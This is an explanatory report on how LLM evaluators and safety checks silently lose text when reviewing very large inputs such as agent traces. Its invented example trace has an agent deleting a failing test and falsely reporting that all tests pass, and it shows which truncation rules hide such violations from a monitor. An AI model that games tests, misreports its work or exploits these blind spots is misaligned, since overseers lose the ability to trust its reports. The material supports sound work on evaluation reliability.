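# Silent truncation and quality loss when LLM evaluators review very large inputs

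## How an LLM evaluator reviews a large input

An LLM evaluator is a large language model, together with the software around it, that reads material and judges it. Researchers often call it an "LLM judge". Its judgment, or verdict, may be a score, a pass or fail, a preference between two candidates or a list of defects. Organisations use evaluators on material that people have no time to read in full, such as case files, large changes to software and the traces of AI agents. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, and its trace is the record of the messages, tool calls and tool results from those steps.

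Material of this kind can exceed what a model takes in at once, or it can fit but still be more than the model uses well. In both cases, the evaluator may return a verdict that looks ordinary. For example, a score of 8 out of 10 with a paragraph of reasons has the same form whether the model read the whole trace or only the first third.

### From file to verdict

A review starts when software gathers the files for the evaluator to judge, and text can already go missing at this step. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for November 2026 record two such faults in CodeMender, a tool that uses Gemini models to find and fix flaws in code. When CodeMender lacked permission to read directories, it reported zero findings instead of an error. It also skipped source files if a comment or string in them matched its patterns for test files or generated code. Before Google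 corrected both faults, a user could get a report with no findings on code that no model had read.

The software then converts the material to text and counts its length in tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes. A token is often a word or part of one. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters, and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words. Machine logs contain far less text per token. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Parsing the Stream*, measured 1.73 characters per token on agent logs in JSON, a data format dense with brackets, quotation marks and escape characters. At that rate, a log of one million characters holds about 578,000 tokens. A program that divides characters by four, which works for reports, would estimate 250,000, less than half the actual count.

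The software then builds a prompt that combines the material with the instructions and the criteria for judging it. The prompt has to fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one call. The answer normally has to fit there too, so a longer input leaves less room for it. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the count includes the system prompt (the standing instructions), every message, tool results, images, documents, tool definitions, and the model's output, including the reasoning it generates before it answers.

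If the total is too large, a system may reject the request, drop the oldest tokens, remove retrieved passages or summarise earlier content, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. Truncation means removing part of the input so that the rest fits. It is silent when neither the verdict nor the record the user sees shows that it happened. Raschka warns that a silent cut at the start of a prompt can remove the system's instructions or the first definition in a document. In a review, those opening lines may well contain the criteria.

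Finally, the model generates its output, and the software parses it by looking for the score, label or list where the instructions asked for it. The parser checks format, so it can reject a missing score or a word in place of a number, but it cannot determine how much of the input a well-formed verdict is based on. For that, the software needs a separate measure called coverage, which is the share of the input that it delivered to at least one completed evaluator call.

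### A trace of 600,000 tokens

In a hypothetical example with round numbers, a workflow trace has 600,000 tokens and the evaluator has a context window of 200,000. Reserving 20,000 tokens for the instructions and output leaves room for 180,000 tokens of the trace in one call, or 30% of it.

Sending the whole trace would take at least four calls, since three can carry only 540,000 tokens. Each call would receive a chunk, a contiguous part of the input that fits comfortably in one call. If the software makes only one call, coverage is 30% if the call completes and zero if it breaks off, even though 180,000 tokens were sent.

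Suppose the agent made one serious error, equally likely to be anywhere in the trace. Even an evaluator that reads perfectly would miss it in 70% of reviews, because the error would not be in the text it received. With three errors in independent places, it would miss all three about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A better model given the same 180,000 tokens would have the same limit, because the calculation already assumes perfect reading. Errors in real traces are less evenly spread, so a cut that keeps the part where most of them occur does less damage than calculated here.

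### Undelivered, unfinished and unused text

A review of that trace can lose text in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

Some text never reaches the model, such as CodeMender's skipped files and the 420,000 tokens outside a single call in the example. The effect on the verdict depends on the criterion. If the criterion requires something to be absent ("the agent did not delete any tests"), missing text can only hide violations, which makes a pass more likely. If it requires something to be present ("the agent ran the tests before it finished"), missing text can remove the proof and cause a sound run to fail.

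Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that how well models answered from truncated input depended heavily on the question. They gave models the last 100,000 characters of 12 real agent traces, about one per cent of a median-sized trace, and asked factual questions about each run. Answers about the user's latest request scored 0.83 out of 1, because that request is usually near the end. Answers about which files the agent had touched over the whole run scored between 0.13 and 0.20. A user who asked only about the latest request would have noticed little wrong with the system.

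A review is unfinished when the model receives the text but the call, or series of calls, ends too early. The model may reach its output limit or fill its context window, or the software may time out. These endings do not always register as errors. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes a field in every successful response that gives the reason generation stopped. Two of its values indicate that the answer was cut short, one by the output limit and the other by a full context window. Software that checks only whether the request succeeded will pass an incomplete review to the parser.

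When the output is cut off, what the parser can recover depends on the order of the output. If the evaluator lists defects first and gives its score last, the score is missing, and the software has to retry, report a failure or use a default. If the score comes first, the parser still gets it, and only the reasons are incomplete. Truncation is harder to detect in a plain list of defects, because three defects out of an intended nine look like a complete list of three.

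Until version 0.23.0, released on 19 November 2026, CodeMender's scan of a code change, for example, could end with exit code 0 even when scan jobs had failed. Programs conventionally use that code for success, and automated checks on new code rely on it to decide whether the change may go ahead. The time limit that Google Cloud had added three days earlier works more openly. When a scan reaches it, CodeMender stops, reports what it has found so far and exits with code 50. But if a scan of a code change has already found a flaw serious enough to block the change, CodeMender exits with code 1 instead, so anyone who looks only at the exit code learns of the flaw but not that the scan was incomplete.

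Unused text, which the model receives but which has no effect on the verdict, is the hardest of these losses to detect. The call ends normally and coverage is 100%, so token counts and stop reasons do not reveal it. The best-known form is "lost in the middle", the tendency of models to miss information in the middle of a long input. The evaluator usually just omits the defect, and the review reads the same as if the defect did not exist. A tester can detect the loss by inserting known errors at known places (planted defects) and counting how many the evaluator finds.

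Quality can suffer even when the input is not enormous. In another experiment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp had an agent follow a chain of 120 files, each containing a number and the name of the next file, and write down the sum of the numbers. The full history in the agent's prompt grew to about 33,000 tokens, a small part of a modern context window, and contained every number. The agent got the sum right in 8 of 30 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to keep a running note at each step, it got the sum right in all 30. The rate does not carry over to reviews, because the test used an agent rather than an evaluator, adding numbers is an unusual task, and the researchers had switched off the model's extended reasoning. But a reviewer who must count violations across a whole trace, or compare an early promise with a late action, faces a similar task.

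### What gets this long, and what a larger window changes

Few single documents reach 600,000 tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text, so the example would be about 1,500 pages, the length of a very long book or the file of a large contract dispute. A code change of 60,000 lines is also about 600,000 tokens, assuming 40 characters per line and Google's rule of four characters per token. Replacing a framework across a large product can change that many lines, not counting the surrounding code. Agent traces are much longer, with a median of about six million tokens in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's sample, which they selected for size.

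The leading models in late 2026 have similar context windows of about a million tokens. The figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Models overview*, the page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Google Cloud's release notes.

| Developer | Models | Context window (tokens) | Output limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 |
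| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000, with at most 922,000 of input | 128,000 |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 4 Carbon, Neon, Hydrogen | 1,048,576, shared by input and output | 65,536 in one segment for Neon and Hydrogen; extendable |

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates to 17 November. Google Cloud also offers Meta's Muse models and a DeepSeek model with windows of up to a million tokens. Some older models still in service, including Claude Haiku 4.5, have the 200,000-token window used in the example.

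Any model in the table could take the whole 600,000-token trace in one call. For inputs of that size, a larger window solves the problem of undelivered text, as long as the text was lost to the window limit and not to a skipped file. Text is lost again when the trace is too big for the larger window. A one-million-token window with the same 20,000 tokens set aside holds 980,000 tokens of trace. That is about 16% of a six-million-token trace, a smaller share than in the invented example.

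The context window a user gets can be smaller than the model's maximum. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 4.8 a window of 500,000 tokens in its chat application, half of what developers get when they call the model directly. OpenAI charges double for input once a prompt to GPT-6 Astra passes 272,000 tokens, and applies the higher rate to the entire request. A team that runs thousands of reviews therefore has good reason to set a limit in its own software well below the model's, and that limit truncates input just as the developer's would.

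A larger context window does little to prevent unfinished reviews. The output limit is separate, time limits don't change, and a longer prompt takes more time to process. If a team fills the extra room with input, the evaluator may have no more space to write its verdict than before.

A model that receives the whole input may still not use all of it. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows. However, NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* reports Google's own result of 95.2% for that model on GraphWalks, at lengths from 256,000 to one million tokens. In GraphWalks, the model gets a long list of links between points and must identify which points can be reached from a given start. This requires reasoning over a long input, so a score this high makes it hard to argue that models cannot use a full window.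 But an evaluator reviewing a trace often has to notice an error that nobody has described to it, and GraphWalks does not measure this because its question specifies what to look for.

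## Input limits, timeouts and where text is cut

A large context window only helps if the text reaches the model. The text may first pass through a log store, a file reader, the evaluation script, a tokenizer and a server or hosted API, and any of these can have its own length limit. These components differ in which part of the text they remove and whether they report it. Defaults also change between versions, sometimes under the same setting name.

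### Log stores and file readers

A trace can lose text before it reaches an evaluator. Loki, a program for storing logs, accepts lines of up to 256 KB by default. According to a request on Red Hat's issue tracker, filed for a customer who uses Loki with OpenShift Logging 6, Loki silently drops longer lines. The customer wants access to a Loki option that shortens long lines instead, because lines over a higher limit would still be dropped.

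If an agent framework writes each step as one line of JSON, the dropped line could be a complete tool result, such as test suite output. Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured 1.73 characters per token on agent logs. At that rate, a line just over the limit holds about 150,000 tokens, a quarter of the 600,000-token example trace. The evaluator's input would then contain the tool call and the agent's next step, but not the result. Coverage calculated from the stored trace would still be 100%.

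Many agent frameworks also cap the length of tool results. If the cap applied while the agent was working, the trace shows what the agent saw, and an evaluator can fairly judge the agent on it. If the evaluator's own file reader cuts the results afterwards, the evaluator has less information than the agent had, and a well-founded action can look like a guess. A similar problem arises when a code host leaves very large files out of the diff (the list of changed lines). A review tool can catch this by comparing the list of changed files with the files whose changes it received.

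Some limits apply to the number of pages rather than the amount of text. As of November 2026, Anthropic accepts at most 600 images or PDF pages in a request, or 100 for models with a 200,000-token window. The 1,500-page contract file from the previous section fits into a million-token window as plain text, but as a PDF it needs at least three requests.

### The evaluation script and the tokenizer

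The script that builds the prompt often has its own length limit. The crudest way to enforce it is a single line of code that keeps a fixed number of characters from the start of the file and drops the rest. This leaves no record of the cut unless the programmer adds one.

A character limit based on an estimate of four characters per token also lets through too much of an agent log. A limit of 720,000 characters, meant to allow 180,000 tokens, lets through about 416,000 tokens, more than twice the 200,000-token window in the example. The trace still does not fit after the script cuts it, so a later layer has to reject it or cut it again.

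Programming libraries offer more careful methods. *trim messages* describes a function in LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, that counts tokens and can keep the last part of a conversation. Developers can use the target model as the counter, which avoids the four-character estimate. According to *Build the Chat Prompt*, the chat framework kani by default keeps the system prompt and any messages the developer has marked as essential, then fills the remaining space with the most recent messages.

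Favouring recent messages suits a review less well than a conversation, where the next reply usually depends on them. An evaluator needs the user's request to judge the rest of an agent trace, and that request is normally in the first message.

Software can also cut the prompt after converting it to tokens. The count is then exact, but the prompt is one long sequence in which the software no longer distinguishes instructions from trace. In vLLM, an engine for running open models, the setting `truncate_prompt_tokens` keeps only the last tokens of the prompt, according to an answer on the project's forum, *Does vLLM support token truncation?* Where vLLM does not support the setting, it may raise an error or ignore it. LangChain documents a similar option that removes tokens from the start and has a default limit of 2,048.

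Other settings make the developer choose whether to truncate. LangChain documents one with the values NONE, START and END. The default, NONE, raises an error when the input is too long. For a reranker, a model that sorts passages by relevance, the default depends on the model and is "likely to raise error", according to LangChain. A team that switches rerankers could therefore have its input cut where it previously got an error, without changing its own code.

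Truncation at this layer is easy to rule out in advance. *When Do Agents Help?* (Metzger, 2026) compares methods for matching classical texts with their English translations. For each model that converts passages to numerical vectors, it lists the longest input beside the model's limit, for example 3,537 tokens against 4,096, and confirms that no input lost text. Most reports of LLM evaluations could do the same by adding one column to a table.

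### Local servers

Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own hardware, sets its default context window according to the machine's graphics memory. In May 2026, Ollama's *Context length* listed defaults of about 4,000 tokens for machines with less than 24 GiB, 32,000 for those with 24 to 48 GiB, and 256,000 above that. The same script can therefore pass less than 1% of the example trace to the model on a laptop and over 40% on a workstation. Ollama's FAQ still listed 4,096 tokens as the general default that month.

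*OLLAMA and max_tokens etc*, a December 2024 post on the forum of the agent framework CrewAI, describes a limit that was lower still. The server log showed a prompt cut from 2,527 tokens to 2,048, a loss of 19%. The user had tried to fix this by setting `max_tokens` to 8,192, but it had no effect. That parameter normally limits the output, while Ollama's context window is set separately with `num_ctx`.

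According to its source code, Ollama version 0.5.13, from early 2025, starts from the newest message and adds older ones, along with the system messages, until the next message would overflow the context window. It drops everything older and records this only in the debug log, which is normally off. In June 2026, FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation* still described the same behaviour, with no error or warning at the default log level.

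Ollama keeps the newest message, whatever its length. A simple evaluator script puts the criteria and the whole trace into a single message, so Ollama has no older messages to drop, and a later stage cuts the raw tokens instead. The December 2024 log line comes from that later stage, which protected only the first four tokens of the prompt. Criteria at the top of the message would be among the first text cut.

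Later versions of Ollama let each request control two kinds of truncation. The `truncate` option applies when the prompt is too long for the context window, and `shift` applies when the window fills up while the model is writing. With `shift` on, the server deletes roughly the oldest half of the history and continues instead of returning an error. An evaluator could start its verdict with the whole trace in its context window and finish after the first half has been deleted. The response includes the reason generation stopped, but Ollama lists no field for text removed from the input.

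### Hosted APIs

Hosted services tend to reject oversized input by default. The September 2026 version of OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes a `truncation` parameter for the Responses API. With the default value, `disabled`, a request that exceeds the context window fails with error code 400. With `auto`, the service drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. OpenAI's listed reasons for an incomplete response include reaching the output limit and triggering a content filter, but not dropped input.

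OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation*, from a 2025 software library, gives an older description of the `auto` setting, in which it drops items from the middle. If the old and current descriptions were each accurate when written, a team that turned the setting on in 2025 used to lose the agent's intermediate steps and now loses the user's request.

The point at which `auto` takes effect is also uncertain. In March 2026, a user of OpenAI's forum reported in *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior* that the service cut anything above about 75,000 tokens to about 72,000, far below the limits of the models involved. This is a single report, but anyone can check it by comparing the tokens sent with the tokens billed.

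A request can exceed the limit even when the script sends very little. *Responses API*, another post on that forum, describes repeated errors for a full context window, although the system prompt had 7,000 characters and the messages were short. The post names two suspected causes, the stored conversation history and file search results, both of which OpenAI adds on its own servers. A script that measures only its own text would not count either.

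Anthropic has changed its handling of long requests at least twice. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* said that models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards returned a validation error if the prompt and maximum output together exceeded the window, and that earlier models had silently truncated instead. As of November 2026, Anthropic rejects any request whose input alone is too long, whatever the model. If the input fits but the requested output might not, models from Claude 4.5 onwards accept the request and stop when the window is full.

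If the input is 190,000 tokens, the requested maximum output is 20,000 and the window is 200,000, a model under the older rule returns an error before it does any work. A model under the newer rule starts the review, but has room for only 10,000 tokens of output, including its reasoning. The newer rule lets more calls finish, since most answers are shorter than the maximum. But when a review does run out of room, it fails at the end instead of the start, and only the stop reason shows that it was cut off.

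Cohere, another developer of language models, offers a setting that removes the least relevant text instead of cutting from the start or end. When `prompt_truncation` is set to `AUTO`, the service divides the supplied documents into chunks, ranks them by relevance and drops the lowest-ranked until the rest fits, according to Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* (September 2026). It always keeps the last few messages and returns an error if they do not fit together with even one document.

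Ranking passages by their similarity to the request is a sensible way to answer a question about a set of documents, because the question indicates what is relevant. A request like "Find any defects in this trace" indicates much less. A password copied into a log file has little in common with that wording, so the passage containing it may well rank low.

The chat applications built on these models have their own rules. According to Anthropic, interfaces such as claude.ai can remove the oldest text first, so a reviewer who pastes in a long trace may have it cut where the API would have returned an error. Some products tell the user when text has been removed. In August 2026, users of Google's coding tool Antigravity discussed one such notice on Google's developer forum, under the title *The server cleared a prefix of the conversation*. They treated it as a bug, but the notice showed that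 the missing text came from the start of the conversation.

### What each cutting rule hides

When the 600,000-token example trace is cut to 180,000 tokens, the truncation rule determines which defects the evaluator can find. Keeping the start leaves tokens 1 to 180,000, and keeping the end leaves tokens 420,001 to 600,000. Cutting the middle leaves, for example, the first 90,000 and the last 90,000. The table shows what happens to five invented events under each rule.

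| Event in the trace | Token position | Keep the start | Keep the end | Cut the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User forbids changes to the main branch | 2,000 | Visible | Lost | Visible |
| Agent copies a password into a log file | 150,000 | Visible | Lost | Lost |
| Agent deletes a failing test | 300,000 | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Agent changes the main branch | 470,000 | Lost | Visible | Lost |
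| Agent reports that all tests pass | 590,000 | Lost | Visible | Visible |

The run has four defects: the exposed password, the deleted test, the forbidden change to the main branch, and a final report that is true only because the test is gone. An evaluator that receives only the start can find the password. One that receives only the end has the change but not the user's ban on it, and the final report but no record of the deleted test, so it has no basis for flagging the change or the report.

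Cutting the middle may give the most misleading picture, because the evaluator reads a clear request and a successful report but none of the violations in between. If the violations were elsewhere, a different rule would do best, but all three rules cut the 240,000 tokens in the centre of this trace, which are 40% of the total.

When two layers cut the input by different rules, the evaluator can receive a part of the trace that nobody intended to select. Suppose the script with the 720,000-character limit keeps the start of the trace, about 416,000 tokens, and the server then keeps the last 180,000 of those. The evaluator receives roughly tokens 236,000 to 416,000, which include neither the user's request nor the agent's final report. Of the five events in the table, it would see only the deleted test. Coverage is 30%, the same as for each of the three rules, so a record of coverage also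 needs to list the ranges the evaluator received.

### Why long reviews fail to finish

After the text reaches the model, the call still has to finish, and long inputs make several kinds of failure more likely.

Some timeouts limit the total duration of a call, while others close a connection that has been idle for a set time, which Metzger put at 600 seconds. The model sends nothing while it processes a long prompt, and it may send nothing while it reasons. Unless the service streams the answer, sending each piece as the model produces it, the connection stays idle until the entire review is ready. Proxies and gateways between the script and the model can have shorter limits, so a longer timeout in the script may make no difference.

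Rate limits, which cap the number of tokens an account can use per minute, also restrict long inputs more than short ones. In an error message from November 2025, quoted in the forum thread *What does "auto" truncation in realtime api actually do?*, an account with a limit of 40,000 tokens per minute had used 37,721 and requested another 5,527, which was 3,248 too many. The service advised waiting 4.872 seconds, exactly the time needed to regain 3,248 tokens at 40,000 per minute. A short wait was enough for that request, but a prompt of 180,000 tokens would presumably never get through under the same limit, because it is four and a half times the full allowance.

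Providers may also set separate limits for long prompts. In October 2025, Anthropic had dedicated rate limits for long-context requests and charged double for input once a request passed 200,000 tokens. By November 2026 it charged the standard price on all its million-token models except Claude Haiku 5.5.

A review can reach its output limit even if the input is far smaller than the context window. In one of Metzger's experiments, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had to match complete Buddhist discourses in Pāli with their English translations, none longer than about 6,600 words, and copy out the English in matching fragments. For the discourse DN 5, the connection dropped during the first request. The second request used all 65,536 output tokens before finishing, and a third with twice that limit succeeded.

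By Google's rule of thumb, 6,600 English words are at most about 11,000 tokens, so the copied text accounts for only a small part of the output. Most of the rest was presumably reasoning, which Metzger had set to high effort, and the structure around the fragments. An evaluator that has to quote evidence for every defect also writes more as its input grows, though this task was not an evaluation.

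Metzger's evaluators ran into the same limit. A panel of three models labelled disputed matches as errors or acceptable variations, with up to 50 labels per request. Two requests to Xiaomi's MiMo v2.6 Flash, for 24 labels each, still failed with 65,536 output tokens. Metzger then asked for four labels at a time and sent the full context with each batch. This worked because each request needed less output; the context was unchanged.

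Reasoning counts as output, which makes this failure harder to predict. One of Anthropic's diagrams of a filling context window ends with a turn in which the model reasons but produces no text response. An API may also return only some of the output generated before the cutoff. In *How do the models handle input sizes over the context window length?*, an OpenAI forum user reports testing GPT-4o with a limit of 100 output tokens. The Responses API returned the partial output, while the older Chat Completions API billed all 100 tokens but returned only 20.

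Splitting the input into chunks avoids some of these problems but adds more calls that can fail. If each call independently has a 2% chance of failing, a four-call review has an 8% chance of at least one failure. A six-million-token trace needs 34 calls of 180,000 tokens, which raises the chance to about 50%. Real failures often happen together, for example during an outage, so fewer reviews would be affected, but each of those would lose more chunks.

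The job that runs the review usually has a time limit as well. A script might make up to six attempts per request, give up on each after 600 seconds without receiving data, and wait 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60 seconds between them. One request that never succeeds would then take just over 62 minutes. A job limited to an hour would end before the script could report the failure, and any queued chunks would go unread.

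### What the software does next

After a failed call, the software can repeat the request, change it, leave the item out or enter a default result. Repeating the request is the right response to a temporary fault. Metzger did this after lost connections, rate limits, server errors and empty or malformed responses, and never regenerated a completed answer. The panel of evaluators needed 780 attempts to get 706 accepted responses, so about one attempt in ten failed even in a study with fairly small inputs. Because the retries depended on technical faults and not on the labels, nobody could keep asking until a model returned a preferred verdict.

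Resending the same request won't help if it failed because it was too large. A single error code can cover both errors that a retry can fix and errors that it can't. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, retries when code 429 signals a temporary rate limit, but Anthropic explains that it treats the code differently when a gateway uses it for an exhausted spending limit.

Changing a request's output limit can fix one problem and cause another. When the input and the output limit together exceed the context window, Claude Code lowers the limit and tries again. If no reduction is enough, it summarises the earlier conversation. Metzger's software instead doubled the limit after a truncated answer, from 16,384 tokens up to 65,536. Each method is reasonable for the fault it addresses. But when an evaluator's window is nearly full, the only solution is to send less input, because a lower limit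 may get the request accepted but may also cut off the verdict, and a higher one gets the request rejected again.

Shortening the input can also turn a reported error into a silent one. Modular, which makes software for running models, has an error type for prompts that are too long, *PromptTooLongError*. It carries the length of the prompt and the limit, so that a program can "truncate and retry". If a script then cuts the text, gets a normal verdict and saves only the verdict, the user never learns that there was an error, even though the server reported it correctly.

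Skipping the item or entering a default score lets a batch of evaluations continue, but either can distort the overall result. When a check decides whether an action may proceed, the default result matters more than the average score. Claude Code can use a model to decide whether an action is safe, and Anthropic's list of its error messages includes "Auto mode classifier transcript exceeded context window". Another message on the list appears when the check could not evaluate an action and is blocking it for safety. A script that defaulted to a pass would approve any action whose history was too long to check.

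## Why a cut goes unnoticed and how to detect it

As long as the instructions reach the model, its verdict on truncated text has the usual format, and the model often cannot detect that text is missing.

The model receives only the text that the software sends it, so if the software has removed whole messages or paragraphs, nothing in the input indicates how long the original was. The prompt can even describe the text as complete. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested evaluators on transcripts of AI agents serving customers, using software that removed the middle of any transcript over 12,000 characters. The software marked the cut, but the prompt still described the transcript as complete.

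The remaining text is often coherent, too. An agent trace consists of complete steps, so it still makes sense when some are missing, and the opening of a long document can usually be understood on its own.

In August 2026, a blogger named Bryan described one such case in *Silent Truncation: A Diagnostic Story About What Your Model Actually Read*, a post drafted with Claude from the blogger's notes. Mistral's Vibe platform cut off a technical document of about 243,000 characters after about 45,000, or 19%. The model received the argument for an architecture but not the description of it. Its review discussed the argument in detail and read like a review of the whole document. Bryan noticed the problem only with a sixth document, when the review ignored a section that had drawn some of the most substantial comments from other models. This is a single report, and the size of the limit seems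 to come at least partly from the model's own answer when asked.

### Why repeated runs and averages do not reveal it

A common check on an evaluator is to run it twice. Im's main evaluator, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same pass or fail verdict both times on 98.2% of 2,160 episodes, each a customer's conversation with an agent. But it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, on only 56.2%.

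Running the evaluator again cannot reveal a cut, because every run receives the same shortened text. In the 600,000-token example trace, an evaluator that receives only the first 180,000 tokens will miss the deleted test at token 300,000 every time. A panel of different models will also miss it if the same script truncates the text for all of them.

Some failures also repeat exactly when rerun. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five evaluators score answers from models trained to coach dental hygiene students. The three evaluators that ran on local hardware left some scores missing, apparently because of parsing problems. The same scores were missing when the researchers reran those items, because they had set the evaluators to minimize random variation.

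For one of these evaluators, Gemma 4 31B, missing scores were more common with longer prompts. Only 137 of its 8,400 scores (1.6%) were missing, but the gaps affected 125 of 1,200 answers. The researchers then compared evaluators only on answers that all five had scored. That makes the comparison fair, but it also removes some of the longest items from the averages.

Averages can hide a cut even when every item has a score. Suppose 50 of 1,000 inputs exceed a limit, and the cut turns a correct fail into a pass for 20 of them. The overall pass rate rises by two percentage points, which a reader could easily attribute to a better batch of inputs. But among the long inputs, 40% of the verdicts are now wrong. Reporting results by input length shows the problem. A sudden change at a particular length suggests a limit in the software, while a gradual change is more likely to have another cause.

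### What changed when evaluators got the full text

The most direct way to measure the effect of a cut is to judge the same items again with the full text. Pall and Im both did this after using length limits in their own evaluation software.

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) introduced IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Twelve models answered them, and a small evaluator, phi4-mini, marked 4,128 of the answers against reference answers. The marking script had undisclosed limits of 600 characters for the question, 300 for the reference answer and 500 for the model's answer. Pall removed these limits and found that a context window of 2,048 tokens was large enough for every item. The limits had cut the reference answer or the model's answer in 449 rows, which phi4-mini then marked again.

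Im had two people label 120 of the episodes, then ran the evaluator on the full transcripts of those episodes. The transcripts ranged from 2,542 to 26,195 characters, and 57 were over the 12,000-character limit. The original software had also cut every tool result to 600 characters, so the full transcripts restored text in some episodes under the limit too. Im tested the evaluator with and without the company policy that the agent was supposed to follow.

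| Evaluator | Items judged again | Verdicts changed | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini (Pall) | 449 | 52 (11.6%) | 19 to correct, 33 to incorrect |
| GPT-4.1 mini without the policy (Im) | 120 | 8 (6.7%) | 5 to pass, 3 to fail |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy (Im) | 120 | 5 (4.2%) | 4 to pass, 1 to fail |

In Pall's case, more than one in ten of the affected verdicts changed, but the changes largely cancelled out. The number of answers marked correct fell by 14, or 0.3% of the 4,128, so anyone who compared only the totals would have seen almost no difference. Pall also changed the size of the context window, which might have changed some verdicts by itself. Marking a sample of uncut rows again under the new settings would show how many.

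Im's conclusions held on the full transcripts. The evaluator's agreement with the human labels changed by at most two percentage points, and no difference was statistically significant. In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent had changed the database when the policy did not allow it. Without the policy in its prompt, the evaluator passed all 11 on the shortened transcripts and 10 on the full ones. With the policy, it passed all 11 on both versions. Missing text therefore explains very little of the evaluator's failure to catch these violations.

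This result is less reassuring for larger inputs and better evaluators. Even the longest transcript kept almost half of its text, including the start and the end, while a single call in the example trace delivers only 30%. GPT-4.1 mini missed nearly all the forbidden changes even with the full text, so the cut could hardly make its results worse. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed only 6 of the 11 when it had the full transcripts and no policy. Im did not test it on shortened transcripts, which could have reduced its accuracy more.

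A different evaluator in the same study did make errors because of missing text. It was a verifier that checked each database change before the agent could make it. It received the 20 most recent messages, each cut to 800 characters, or only the last eight if the total exceeded 6,000 characters.

In one episode, the verifier rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because the order's pending status "is not confirmed by the conversation". The status was at character 950 of a 1,304-character tool result. The software then blocked the change. In another episode, cutting the conversation to eight messages removed the step in which the customer had proved their identity. The verifier rejected valid requests three times, and the agent gave up.

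Im traced the fault in these two episodes but did not measure how often it affected the outcome. It could have been common in the online shop tasks, where 59.4% of tool results exceeded 800 characters, compared with 27.5% in the airline tasks.

The verifier looked for proof that a condition had been met, so missing text made it too strict. The main evaluator, which tended to pass an episode unless something looked wrong, passed both of these failed episodes. Im also found a similar fault in the software that prepared material for the human annotators, and fixed it before they began labelling. Otherwise, the labels might have contained the same kind of error as the verdicts they were meant to check.

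*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences, but its design makes them harder to interpret. Evaluators had to predict which of two pieces of code a developer had preferred. For six evaluators with token limits between 2,048 and 4,096, the study compared accuracy on prompts that fitted with accuracy on those that had to be truncated.

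Across three kinds of coding task, accuracy was lower on truncated prompts in 16 of 18 comparisons. The drops in those 16 ranged from about one percentage point to 29. The largest was for Atla Selene 1 on code completion, which scored 47% on full prompts and 18% on truncated ones. Both exceptions came from the same small model. In one, it scored 55% on full prompts and 100% on truncated ones, which suggests that the truncated group had very few examples.

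The two groups contained different examples, and the truncated ones were longer. Longer code may be harder to judge even when none of it is cut, so truncation may account for only part of the difference. Guessing between two answers would give about 50% accuracy, so guessing alone doesn't explain 18%. The evaluator may have given invalid verdicts, or verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places. To isolate the effect of truncation, one could truncate the prompts that fit and compare the results with those for the full versions.

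The evidence so far does not support a general error rate for truncated input. The effect depends on whether the missing text matters for the criterion and whether the evaluator would have used it. Teams can measure the effect on their own material by re-judging their longest items with the full text. Im's re-run of 120 episodes, with both versions of the evaluator, cost 64 US cents.

### Whether evaluators notice a visible cut

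Some cuts leave visible signs, such as a sentence that stops halfway. The available tests do not establish that evaluators reliably lower their scores for such text, so users cannot count on a low score to warn them of a cut.

DeShong and colleagues compared 35 coaching answers cut off at an output limit of 1,536 tokens with 365 others from the same two models. Five evaluators scored each answer separately, on scales from 0 to 1. All five scored the truncated answers lower for following instructions, by 0.17 to 0.68, and four also scored them much lower for relevance.

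Completeness scores hardly differed between the truncated and untruncated answers. Four evaluators scored the truncated answers lower, by at most 0.054, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored them slightly higher, at 0.807 compared with 0.781. DeShong and colleagues regard the higher score as a clear failure.

Another possible explanation for the stable completeness score is that the feedback was complete. Nearly all the truncated answers gave their feedback and then continued with repeated, unrelated or invented text until they reached the limit, so the limit may have removed only more of this extra text. The extra text could also explain the low relevance scores. All 35 answers came from versions of one model, Qwen3-8B, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the cut from that model's tendency to keep writing after giving its feedback.

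Evaluators did much better when they could compare a cut answer with the complete one. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) shortened 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length. Five evaluators saw both versions side by side and preferred the complete one in 88% to 100% of cases. With only 25 pairs, three errors are enough to lower a score to 88%.

A preference for longer text could produce the same result, and three of the five evaluators tended to prefer a padded answer to a shorter one with the same content. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, so length alone is unlikely to explain their choices. The complete answer also always came first, but Soumik found that order had very little effect on these models.

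In this test, the evaluator could see what was missing from the shortened answer by comparing it with the complete one. An evaluator that reviews a single trace can't make that comparison. Soumik also made the cuts at the ends of sentences, so the shortened answers contained no broken text. A better test of whether evaluators notice a cut would stop finished, well-written answers mid-sentence and have the evaluator score the complete and cut versions in separate calls.

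### Counting tokens and checking that each item fits

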